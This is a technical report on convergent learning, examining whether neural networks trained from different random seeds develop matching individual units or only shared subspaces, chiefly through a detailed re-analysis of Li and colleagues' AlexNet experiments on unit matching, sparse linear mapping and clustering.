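# Single-neuron matches and shared subspaces in independently trained neural networks

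## Units, spans and bases in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, usually perform about equally well, although their weights look nothing alike. To see whether such networks are alike inside, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared image classifiers that differed only in their random start. They found close counterparts for some individual neurons, while others matched only in groups.

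How much we learn from studying a single network closely depends partly on whether the same neurons recur in other networks. A description of one network's neurons carries over to another if the same neurons recur there, but not if the networks share only the space that their neurons jointly span.

### Layers, units and seeds

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list for the next layer. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

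In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, each layer slides small filters across the whole picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Li and colleagues count each channel as one unit, so the first layer of their networks, with 96 channels of 55 by 55 values, had 96 units.

Units in different networks are usually compared by what they do rather than by their weights, because a unit's weights only have meaning relative to the units that feed it. When both networks are given the same d inputs a₁, …, a_d, the activation vector of unit v is the list of its outputs, (z_v(a₁), …, z_v(a_d)). Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, prefer this vector to the weights because it captures the unit as an input-output function and takes account of which inputs actually occur. The most common measure of similarity between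 two activation vectors is their correlation, which equals 1 when the two units rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when there is no linear relation between them.

A seed is the number that initializes a random-number generator. It determines a network's starting weights and often the order of the training examples. Networks trained with different seeds therefore come from independent runs of the same training recipe.

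### Why the order of the units is arbitrary

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. Its output is a sum with one term per unit:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_nσ(w_n·x + b_n)

Here w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and the bias of unit j, σ is the activation function, and a_j holds the outgoing weights, which connect unit j to the next layer. Because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, swapping units 3 and 7, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, changes the network's weights but not the function it computes. This property, called permutation symmetry, holds for any activation function as long as every unit in the layer uses the same one.

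A layer of n units has n! possible orderings (n × (n−1) × … × 1). For 96 units, that gives about 10¹⁵⁰ weight settings that compute the same function, and the counts for different layers multiply. Training doesn't favor any ordering, so unit 12 of one network has no special relation to unit 12 of another, and any comparison has to begin with a search for matching units.

Units in a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. Correlation does not depend on the scale of a unit's output, so this rescaling does not affect comparisons based on correlation.

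*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) cites a 1993 result by Chen and colleagues that, in a plain layered network with generic weights, the only transformations that preserve the function at every setting of the weights are reordering the units and a few changes specific to the activation function, such as rescaling for the ReLU. Particular settings can have additional equivalents, and an example below depends on one.

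### Spans and bases

The span of a set of units is the set of all weighted sums of their activation vectors. Wang and colleagues chose it to describe a group of units because every unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If a group of units X in one network and a group Y in another have the same span, then for any weighted sum the next layer takes of X, some choice of weights on Y gives the same values on all the inputs. The next layer can therefore get the same information from either group.

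A basis is a set of directions that can be combined in exactly one way to reach each point in a space. On a flat sheet of paper, "right" and "up" form one basis and the two diagonals form another, so a point's coordinates depend on which basis is used. In a neural network layer, each input can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per unit, where each coordinate is the strength of that unit's response. These axes are the layer's native basis. A researcher can describe the same points along other axes, but each new coordinate will then be a mixture of the units' responses.

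### Three ways to align two layers

Suppose two networks each map the same thousand images to a set of points. How closely the two sets match depends on which transformations we may apply to one before comparing it with the other.

The strictest rule allows only a permutation, which reorders the axes. A good fit then means that individual units in one network have individual counterparts in the other. A looser rule allows a rotation, which turns the whole cloud rigidly (the term here includes mirror images). Rotations preserve the distance between every pair of inputs, so a good fit means that both networks treat the same images as similar and the same images as different, but it doesn't show that single units match. The loosest rule allows any linear map, which builds each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the old ones and may stretch the cloud in one direction and squash it in another.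 If such a map fits well, the second network's activations can be written as weighted sums of the first's. If linear maps fit well in both directions, the two networks' activations have the same span.

Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that every permutation is a rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so with the same measure of error, the best fit cannot get worse as the allowed maps widen from permutations to rotations to all linear maps. Only the size of each improvement is informative. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) fitted all three kinds of map between independently trained networks and expressed the average error as a fraction of the cloud's diameter. Their rotations also allowed one overall change of scale.

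| Pair of networks | Permutation | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (a small language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 (an image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

In both pairs, most of the improvement comes from allowing a rotation, and allowing stretching as well adds little. The networks in each pair match much more closely in the shape of their activation clouds than in their axes.

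A good linear fit can also be uninformative. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that a similarity score which ignores all invertible linear maps cannot tell layers apart once they have at least as many units as there are test inputs, provided the activations are not degenerate. With 4,096 units and 1,000 images, for example, a linear map has enough weights to reproduce any target on those images. They also object that such a score treats directions along which the activations hardly vary the same as directions along which they vary most, although they found that the high-variance directions are the ones consistent across networks.

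### Two networks with two units each

Let network A have two units whose values, x₁ and x₂, vary independently from input to input and with equal variance. No activation function has acted on them yet. Network B, on the same inputs, has the units

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

An input that gives (3, 1) in A gives about (2.83, 1.41) in B.

The correlation between x₁ and y₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The correlations of x₁ with y₂ and of x₂ with y₁ are the same, and the correlation of x₂ with y₂ is −0.71. Each unit is equally strongly correlated with both units of the other network, and none has an exact counterpart. Because the squared correlation is one half, the best single partner accounts for only half of a unit's variance. A unit-by-unit comparison would therefore find a mediocre match for every unit.

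Yet the two networks carry identical information. The formulas above are a linear map that predicts B from A without error, and x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2, x₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2 recovers A from B. The map is a rotation in the broad sense, a turn combined with a reflection, so it preserves all distances. For example, (3, 1) and (2.83, 1.41) both lie √10 from the origin. A correlation of 0.71 is therefore ambiguous on its own. It could come from two units that share half their content and differ in the rest, or from two pairs of units that span the same plane using different axes.

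Correlations within each network cannot show whose axes are the natural ones, because x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and, since their variances are equal, so are y₁ and y₂. Only finer statistics can distinguish the two descriptions. If x₁ and x₂ each follow a bell curve, y₁ and y₂ are also fully independent, and the data show no preferred pair of axes. For any other distribution, only A's axes give independent values, and independent component analysis searches for axes with that property. Nelson and colleagues tried it on the networks in the table, and it closed 25% of the gap between permutation and rotation for the Pythia pair and 40% for the ResNet pair.

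### What a ReLU changes

Suppose A's next layer computes p·x₁ + q·x₂. For any p and q, B's next layer can produce the same number by giving y₁ the weight (p + q)/√2 and y₂ the weight (p − q)/√2. In a purely linear network, one with no activation functions, the next layer can compensate in this way for any rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) writes the two-layer case as f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. If the first layer's output is rotated by a matrix O and the second layer applies the reverse rotation, the result is W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals f(x) because the rotations cancel. A single unit in such a network could represent almost anything without changing the output, so the native axes have no significance for the computation.

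A ReLU between the layers prevents the cancellation because it acts on each axis separately. With a ReLU on every unit, network A maps the inputs (x₁, x₂) = (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 1) and (0, 0), which the next layer can distinguish. In B, the values before the ReLU are (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0). The ReLU maps both to (0, 0), so no choice of later weights can distinguish the two inputs. The units of A and B span the same plane before the ReLU, but the ReLU cuts that plane along different lines in each network.

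The activation function determines how much a layer's basis can change without changing the network's output. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out the permitted changes for several activation functions in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) collect more in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

| Activation function | Changes of axes that the next layer can undo |
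|---|---|
| None (linear network) | Any invertible linear map |
| Radial (rescales the whole vector according to its length) | Any rotation |
| ReLU | Reordering; positive rescaling of single units |
| Tanh (an S-shaped curve through zero) | Reordering; sign flips |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) | Reordering |

The radial function is nonlinear but has no preferred axes, so nonlinearity alone does not tie a computation to its units. A computation is tied to its units when the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, at least for functions like the last three in the table.

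### Privileged is not the same as convergent

A single network's basis is privileged if its computation depends on the native axes, so that a rotation would damage it. The basis is convergent if networks trained from different seeds develop the same axes, up to reordering. Showing that a ReLU network has a privileged basis therefore doesn't establish that ReLU networks share their axes.

A basis can be privileged without being convergent. Suppose the task is to return two numbers, x₁ and x₂, unchanged. One network does this with four units, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), because ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁ and likewise for x₂. A second network uses ReLU(y₁), ReLU(−y₁), ReLU(y₂) and ReLU(−y₂), with y₁ and y₂ as above, and recovers x₁ and x₂ through its output weights. Both networks are correct on every possible input. In either one, a random rotation of the four values just before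 the ReLU would cause errors that the next layer could not correct. Yet no unit in the first network is a copy of any unit in the second. Their spans also overlap only in part. After the ReLU, each layer spans four dimensions, and the two layers share only the two dimensions that the output needs.

The example is an easy case because the kinks of the paired ReLUs cancel, leaving a task that needed no ReLU. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that the axes must match under conditions that rule out this kind of redundancy. Whether real training runs come close to those conditions is an empirical question. Brown and colleagues studied their own image networks and concluded that the basis mattered but was not unique.

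*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a privileged basis as one that encourages features (properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with units, but stresses that even within one network they often do not.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain both kinds of space. Every block of the network adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because the blocks read from and write to this vector through linear maps, one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. The units inside the blocks cannot be rotated this way because they pass through an activation function.

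Training can still make some axes stand out even when the computation does not depend on them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a few coordinates of the residual stream that take on extremely large values. They removed a slight axis dependence from a model's normalization step, then rotated the whole model at random. Its performance barely changed, so the function did not rely on those coordinates. They tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight. They call the basis privileged because its coordinates stand out statistically, but it would not qualify under a stricter definition that requires rotation to affect the computation.

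Khosla and Williams use "privileged" for axes that agree across networks, which this report calls convergence. Their names for the two rival predictions are clearer. The convergent basis hypothesis is that networks trained from different seeds arrive at similar units. The arbitrary basis hypothesis is that they arrive at similar subspaces, but each network's axes are randomly rotated relative to the others'.

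## Pairing single units across networks trained from different seeds

If the convergent basis hypothesis is right, each unit in one network should have a counterpart in a second network that responds to the same inputs. Li and colleagues searched for these counterparts in 2015, first for a workshop and then for a paper at the ICLR 2016 conference. In the thesis *Evaluating the Intrinsic Similarity between Neural Networks*, Ashmore (2015) also paired units across separate networks, and reported that two networks could then be combined with no appreciable loss of accuracy. Ashmore's thesis was aimed at uses such as building ensembles, while Li and colleagues wanted to know which units recur.

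### Four networks that differ only in their seed

Li and colleagues trained four networks modeled on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Each has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. The original AlexNet was split across two graphics processors, so in three of its convolutional layers each channel received input from only half the channels in the layer below. Li and colleagues removed this split so that any grouping of units would come from training, not the wiring.

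All four networks learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Their top-1 accuracies (the share of validation images classified correctly on the first guess) were 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84%, close to the original's 59.3%. Because the four scores are so close, differences inside the networks can't be explained by one of them having learned the task better.

Li and colleagues then ran the whole validation set through each network and compared the units' outputs. For a convolutional layer, a unit's activation vector has one entry for every position in every image, which in conv1 means 3,025 entries per image. The correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of another is

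c_ij = E[(X_i − μ_i)(Y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where X_i and Y_j are the two units' outputs, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is the average over all images and positions. Two units therefore score highly only if they respond at the same places in the same images.

A measure independent of scale seems to have been a sensible choice, because similar units can have quite different average activations in different networks. In conv2, a unit for horizontal lines averaged 121.8 in the first network, while similar units in the second and fourth averaged about 27. Within a layer, the most active unit averaged one or two orders of magnitude more than the least active. The sorted averages traced roughly the same curve in all four networks, but the units at the top of the curve differed. The two most active conv1 units in the first network respond to plain patches of black or light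 blue, and none of the top eight in the second or third network does.

### From a table of correlations to a set of pairs

For each layer, the correlations between all units of one network and all units of another form a square table, 96 by 96 for conv1 and 384 by 384 for conv3 and conv4. Li and colleagues used this table to pair units in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit of the first network with the unit of the second that it correlates with most, so several units may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once and chooses the pairing with the largest total correlation.

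A made-up layer with three units per network shows the difference. Rows are units of network A and columns are units of network B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Semi-matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, for an average correlation of 0.90. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. The best of the six possible one-to-one pairings matches A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total correlation of 2.00. (Matching A2 with B1 and A1 with B3 instead gives 1.85.) The average drops to 0.67, entirely because A2's correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.15.

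That 0.15 is misleading about A2, because network B does contain a very similar unit. B3 is the unit without a close match, since no unit in A correlates with it above 0.25. Semi-matching from A's side doesn't reveal this because it never picks B3.

The last step reorders the columns so that the chosen pairs lie on the diagonal:

| | B1 | B3 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **0.95** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
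| A2 | 0.85 | **0.15** | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.90** |

This is the permutation of B that brings it closest to A. If the two networks had the same units in a different order, every entry on the diagonal would be 1. For conv1, Li and colleagues found many high values on the diagonal, but most of these were below 1.

Trying every one-to-one pairing is infeasible for 96 units, let alone 384, but Khosla and Williams explain why it is unnecessary. Suppose each unit can split its match among several partners, as long as the fractions add up to one for every unit in both networks. The total correlation is then a linear function of the fractions, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the flat-sided region of allowed fractions. The corners are exactly the one-to-one pairings, so a standard optimizer finds the best one without listing them all. In the code notebook that Li and colleagues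 released, the calculation took about 11 seconds for conv1 and 12 minutes for conv4.

Both procedures are still in use. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), lists the approach as "correlation match". The version of semi-matching in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses one set of inputs to choose the partners and a separate set to measure how well they correlate, so that chance fits don't inflate the result. Li and colleagues used the same images for both steps, but they computed each correlation over so many images and positions that chance probably made little difference to their results.

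### How many units have a partner

The matching results compare the first two of the four networks. The shares in the second column come from the paper, and the other figures come from the notebook.

| Layer (units) | Units with no partner correlated above 0.5 | Average correlation, semi-matching | Average correlation, one-to-one | Units with the same partner under both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
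| conv1 (96) | 17% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% |
| conv2 (256) | 37% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% |
| conv3 (384) | 63% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% |
| conv4 (384) | 92% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% |
| conv5 (256) | 75% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% |

About five out of six units in conv1 have a recognizable counterpart, compared with only about one in twelve in conv4. On average, matches get steadily worse from conv1 to conv4, then improve slightly in conv5. The paper's text describes conv1 and conv5 as the best-matched layers, but its averages are higher for conv2 and conv3 than for conv5.

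Layer size can't explain the fall. A unit in a wider layer has more candidates, which should raise its best correlation by chance alone. Yet conv4 has four times as many candidates as conv1 and far worse matches.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the comparison on four newer image networks (two ResNets and two VGGs), again pairing networks that differed only in their seed. One-to-one matching again worked best in the earliest layers and got worse with depth. In ResNet-18, the average correlation between matched units ranged from 0.72 in the best layer to 0.20 in the worst. The decline with depth is therefore not limited to AlexNet, the only architecture Li and colleagues tested.

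### The best and worst pairs

The conv1 average of 0.70 combines units that match very well with others that match badly. The semi-matching correlations range from nearly 1 for the best-matched unit down to about 0.3 for the worst.

To interpret these numbers, Li and colleagues displayed the image patches that most excite each unit in the eight best and eight worst pairs in each layer. The best pairs were near-perfect counterparts in every layer shown, so even conv4 has a few units that recur almost exactly in both networks. In the worst pairs, the two units responded to visibly different things. They concluded that each network learns some features that are not represented in the other, "at least not by a single neuron".

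More recent networks show the same contrast. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) introduced a form of matching that leaves a chosen share of the units unpaired. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla applied it to two ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds, then generated the image that most excites each unit in the best-matched and worst-matched tenths. The images were nearly identical within the well-matched pairs and clearly different within the poorly matched ones.

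Correlation might, however, miss a partner. It detects only linear relationships, and two units can be closely related in other ways. For example, if x varies symmetrically around zero, x² has no correlation with x, although x determines it completely. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's output reduces uncertainty about the other's:

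I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of output values a and b. If the units are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Any dependence, linear or not, makes the sum positive. To estimate the probabilities, Li and colleagues sampled 60,000 activations and sorted them into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for outputs at or near zero, which are very common after a ReLU.

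Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same, and the overall results did not change. This is good evidence that the close matches are not an artifact of the measure. It is weaker evidence that the unmatched units have no partners, because the published comparison covers only conv1 and conv2, where correlation had already found partners for most units. Some units in conv3 to conv5 could still have partners that correlation missed because the relationship is nonlinear.

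### Units that share a best partner

Most units get the same partner whether or not partners must be exclusive. Li and colleagues observed that when the partners differ, the one-to-one partner is often a much worse match. They suggested that the two networks may use different numbers of units for the same subspace. In their example, one network spans a subspace of human faces with six filters and the other with five. One-to-one matching can pair five of the six sensibly, but the sixth gets whichever unit is left over, perhaps one that has nothing to do with faces. A2 in the made-up table is in the same position as the sixth filter.

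Forced pairs of this kind can distort a comparison between whole networks. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla simulated a reference network of 100 units and two candidates. The first candidate contained counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 units of pure noise. The second had 100 units, of which 80 matched the reference. A method that had to match every unit scored the first candidate 0.34 and the second 0.42, so the network with fewer true counterparts ranked higher. When the method could leave units unmatched, the scores became 0.72 and 0.65, which correctly placed the first candidate above the second.

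In the 2015 networks, though, forced pairing accounts for little of the mismatch, since the gap between the two averages is never more than 0.05. Only the units that change partners contribute to this gap, and the table implies that they lose about 0.15 on average in conv1 and 0.06 in conv4. A few must lose far more. Semi-matching would let the sixth face filter share a partner, yet the semi-matching average still falls from 0.70 in conv1 to 0.37 in conv4, a drop too large for unequal numbers of otherwise similar units to explain.

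### What a missing partner can mean

The percentages depend on the threshold. Li and colleagues called 0.5 a modest threshold and gave no further argument for it. At a correlation of 0.5, one unit accounts for a quarter of the other's variance, so a unit above the threshold may still differ considerably from its partner. Some units below the threshold are also related to units in the other network. For conv4 to average 0.37 with only 8% of its units above 0.5, the other 92% must average about 0.3 or more. The ranking of the layers is more reliable than the percentages, because the average correlations don't depend on a threshold and give the same ranking.

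It is harder to say whether 0.3 is high. Photographs make the activations of many units rise and fall together (a busy patch of texture excites edge detectors of many kinds), so the best of 384 candidates may correlate somewhat with almost any unit. Li and colleagues did not report a baseline for what their search would find between layers with unrelated axes. Later studies estimate one by randomly rotating one network's axes before matching. A pair of untrained networks is another possible baseline. Kapoor and colleagues found lower scores in untrained networks than in trained ones, so shared architecture and images do not produce all of the agreement.

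The search could also miss a counterpart that exists. It compared only units in the same layer, so a feature that appears in conv3 of one network and conv4 of the other counts as unmatched in both. It also compared outputs position by position, so the correlation between two otherwise identical units falls if one responds a few pixels to the left of the other. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared only the central position of each channel. They acknowledge the same weakness but cite earlier work in which the best shift between convolutional layers was usually close to zero.

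The ambiguity in the earlier two-unit example is the most important one, and it gets worse when a feature is spread over more units. Suppose a unit u in the first network equals (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k)/√k, where v₁ to v_k are uncorrelated units of the second network with equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two units, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. So a unit spread evenly over four or more others has no partner above 0.5, even though those others together predict it without error. The correlation for ten units is about the same as the best correlation for the worst-matched units in conv1.

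Low correlations alone therefore can't show whether the second network never learned a feature or represents it in a different form. Li and colleagues interpret the weakest conv1 pairs as rare filters that networks do not always learn, but later they allow that the representations may be unique to each network or that one-to-one pairing may be too simple a model of how they relate. To find out which, they tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of several units in the other network instead of a single partner.

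## Predicting one unit from a few, and clustering units into subspaces

After pairing single units, Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, then sorted the units of both networks into groups. These experiments led to their best-known conclusion, that independently trained networks share small subspaces but span them with different basis vectors.

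### The mapping layer

Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer, which they call a mapping layer, to turn the first network's activations into the second's. For a convolutional layer it is a 1×1 convolution. At each position in the image, it predicts unit i of the second network from the first network's units at the same position:

ŷ_i = w_i1·x₁ + w_i2·x₂ + … + w_is·x_s

Here s is the number of units in the layer, and the same weights apply at every position. Together the weights form an s × s table W with one row per predicted unit. One-to-one matching corresponds to a table with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The mapping layer drops that restriction, and training looks for the weights that minimize

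(average squared prediction error) + λ Σ |w_ij|

The second term is an L1 penalty, and a regression that uses it is called a lasso. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

Before training, they normalized every unit to have mean zero and standard deviation 1/√N, where N is the number of values in the layer's output for one image (290,400 in conv1). Otherwise, the few most active units would have dominated the error. The scaling also gives each layer's output an average squared length of 1, which makes errors roughly comparable between layers.

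### Local and distributed codes

The L1 penalty pulls every weight toward zero with the same force, whatever the weight's size, so weights that barely improve the prediction end up at exactly zero. The penalty is also larger when the predicted unit is spread over more units of the other network. If a unit is spread evenly over k uncorrelated units, predicting it perfectly takes k weights of 1/√k, which add up to √k. The penalty is then λ for an exact copy, 2λ for a unit spread over four others and 10λ for one spread over a hundred. As λ rises, the penalty outweighs the reduction in prediction error first for the most widely spread units.

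The mapping layer can help address whether a neural code is local or distributed. In a local code, a single unit represents a feature, the extreme case being a "grandmother neuron" that responds only to one's grandmother. A distributed code represents a feature as a pattern across many units. Li and colleagues interpret a good one-to-one match as a sign of a local code, and a unit that has no such match but is predictable from a few others as a sign of a "slightly distributed" one. If accurate prediction required a dense table of weights, the code would be fully distributed, and each unit would matter only as one of many vectors spanning a large space.

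*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) applies similar reasoning to neuroscience. It predicts the responses of neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex, from the internal variables of a model. If a few variables are enough, the model and the brain area probably represent motion in a similar form, but if many contribute, one representation may be a rotated version of the other.

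### The prediction errors

Li and colleagues trained mapping layers with several penalty strengths and recorded the prediction error after 4,500 training steps.

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
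| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

In conv1, a penalty of 10⁻³ sets most weights to zero but barely changes the error. For closer study they chose a somewhat stronger penalty, 10⁻²·⁶, which gave an error of 0.235 and used an average of 4.7 source units per predicted unit. In conv2 they chose 10⁻³, which used an average of 2.5 source units. They concluded that conv1 and conv2 represent some features in single units and spread others over a few units.

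Li and colleagues' released notebook lists three source units for one conv1 unit, with weights of 0.352, 0.265 and 0.008. The third contributes almost nothing, so the first two predict the unit in roughly similar proportions. This resembles the earlier example of two networks that represent the same plane along different axes.

### What an error of 0.5 means

For comparison with the error of 0.170, a map with all its weights at zero appears to have an error of 0.5. Li and colleagues trained their networks with the software library Caffe, and the mapping layers in their notebook are Caffe models. Caffe's standard squared-error loss, defined in its *Euclidean Loss Layer*, is half the average squared distance between prediction and target. The scaled targets have an average squared length of 1, so predicting zero for every target would give an error of 0.5. This is an inference, since neither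 the paper nor the notebook specifies the exact loss function.

The table itself supports the inference. Take a source unit whose correlation with the target is r, and give it a weight w while all other weights stay at zero. With the factor of one half included, the objective changes by

(w² − 2wr)/(2s) + λ|w|

When r is positive, a weight can make this negative only if r is greater than λs. In conv1, where s is 96, a penalty of 10⁻² therefore removes all of a unit's predictors unless at least one correlates with it above 0.96. In the other layers, λs is greater than 1 at this penalty, and no correlation can exceed 1, so every weight in the best map is zero. The same is true of all five layers at 10⁻¹. By this calculation, nine entries in the table should have empty maps, and they all lie between 0.477 and 0.518.

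We can therefore learn little about the networks from the jump in conv1 from 0.172 to 0.484. A penalty of 10⁻² would produce a similar jump even if every unit had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.95.

If predicting nothing gives an error of 0.5, then 1 − error/0.5 is the share of the units' variance that a map explains. In conv1, the share is 66% without an L1 penalty and 53% for the chosen sparse map. The penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, so the same few source units could predict somewhat better if their weights were refitted without it. In conv2, the shares are only 26% and 22%. Li and colleagues point out that the sparse conv2 map is nearly as accurate as the dense one, but neither predicts the second network well.

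The average of 2.5 source units in conv2 counts any target unit that has lost all its predictors as zero, so a low average can mean that a few units suffice or that none helped enough. At the penalties chosen for the two layers, λs is about 0.25, so a unit spread evenly over 18 or more uncorrelated units would have all its weights set to zero. The sparse maps alone therefore can't rule out a fully distributed code for the variance they leave unexplained.

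### Why the deeper layers remain open

Even without a penalty, the maps for conv3, conv4 and conv5 predicted poorly. Li and colleagues suggested that the representations might be unique to each network, or that training might have failed to find a good map. They said they did not fully understand the cause and drew no strong conclusion. They left these layers out of the rest of the sparse-prediction analysis.

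In every layer, the map with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ had a lower error than the map with no penalty, which suggests a training failure. A penalty cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data. It can reduce error on new data by preventing overfitting, but overfitting is unlikely here because each predicted unit has at most 384 weights and every image supplies at least 169 positions to fit them to.

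A comparison with the earlier one-to-one matches is more informative. A partner whose correlation with a unit is r explains a share r² of that unit's variance. Because the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, squaring the average correlation gives a minimum for the average share of variance that single partners explain.

| Layer | Variance explained by the unpenalized map | Minimum explained by one-to-one partners |
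|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 66% | 44% |
| conv2 | 26% | 26% |
| conv3 | 13% | 20% |
| conv4 | 4% | 12% |
| conv5 | 3% | 15% |

A mapping layer can reproduce the one-to-one match by using one weight per row, so a fully trained layer should do at least as well, but in conv3 to conv5 the trained maps did worse. If the inference about the loss is right, training stopped well short of the best map, and the large errors in these layers are not evidence that the networks lack common subspaces.

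Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also blame the optimization, which they say can get stuck in poor local minima. But this objective, a squared error plus an L1 penalty, is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is also a global one. Slow convergence is a more plausible explanation, especially since units in the same layer are often correlated.

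Without the penalty, a matrix formula gives the best least-squares map directly, with no gradual training. Csiszárik and colleagues used it on pairs of newer image networks that differed in their starting weights and data order. They judged each map by feeding its output into the rest of the second network. For two Inception V1 networks trained to recognize attributes of faces, the combined network kept at least 98.7% of the second network's accuracy at every layer they tested, including the deepest, though always guessing the more common answer would keep 87.6%. On two smaller architectures, the least-squares maps worked at many layers but ruined the accuracy at several others. Still, these results show that linear maps between deep layers can preserve much of the information that the second network's accuracy depends on.

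Csiszárik and colleagues also repeated the sparse version on a ten-layer network whose convolutional layers have 16 to 64 units. Accuracy dropped sharply once 80–90% of the weights were zero, which in these layers leaves about 2 to 13 source units for each predicted unit. When they trained the map to reproduce the second network's final output instead of its activations, more weights could be zero before accuracy dropped. They conclude that some sparse alignment is possible but that the relationship between two layers is usually more complex than a pairing of units.

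### Clustering by prediction weights

Knowing which units predict a given unit does not yet show which units belong together. For conv1, Li and colleagues arranged the sparse weights in a larger table,

B = [I, W; Wᵀ, I]

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower halves, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. B lists the 192 units of both networks along each side. The entry for two units from different networks is the prediction weight that connects them, and the entry for two different units of the same network is zero. The notebook uses absolute values, since a strongly negative weight connects two units as much as a strongly positive one.

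They then applied hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which joins the two units with the largest entry, treats them as one cluster and repeats. The link between two clusters is the average over all pairs with one unit in each. Take units a₁ and a₂ in one network and b₁ and b₂ in the other, with these weights:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The procedure first joins a₁ with b₁, at 0.8, and then a₂ with b₂, at 0.7. The link between these two clusters is the average of 0.4, 0.5 and two zeros, or 0.225. Joining them gives a group with two units from each network. For conv1, 191 merges combine all the units into a single tree.

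Most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network, which Li and colleagues interpret as pairs that predict each other best. But the design of the matrix B largely guarantees this result, because its entry for any two units of the same network is zero, so they can't form a pair while any positive link remains.

The somewhat larger clusters are more informative, because several units from each network join only if prediction weights connect them. Li and colleagues showed two of these clusters and described each as a four-dimensional subspace spanned by four units in each network. In the notebook, each example is a run of eight neighboring units in the tree's order. One run has four units from each network, and the other has five from one and three from the other. "Four-dimensional" is therefore an approximate count of units. Li and colleagues did not calculate the dimension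 of the space spanned by each network's units or check that the two networks' spaces coincide.

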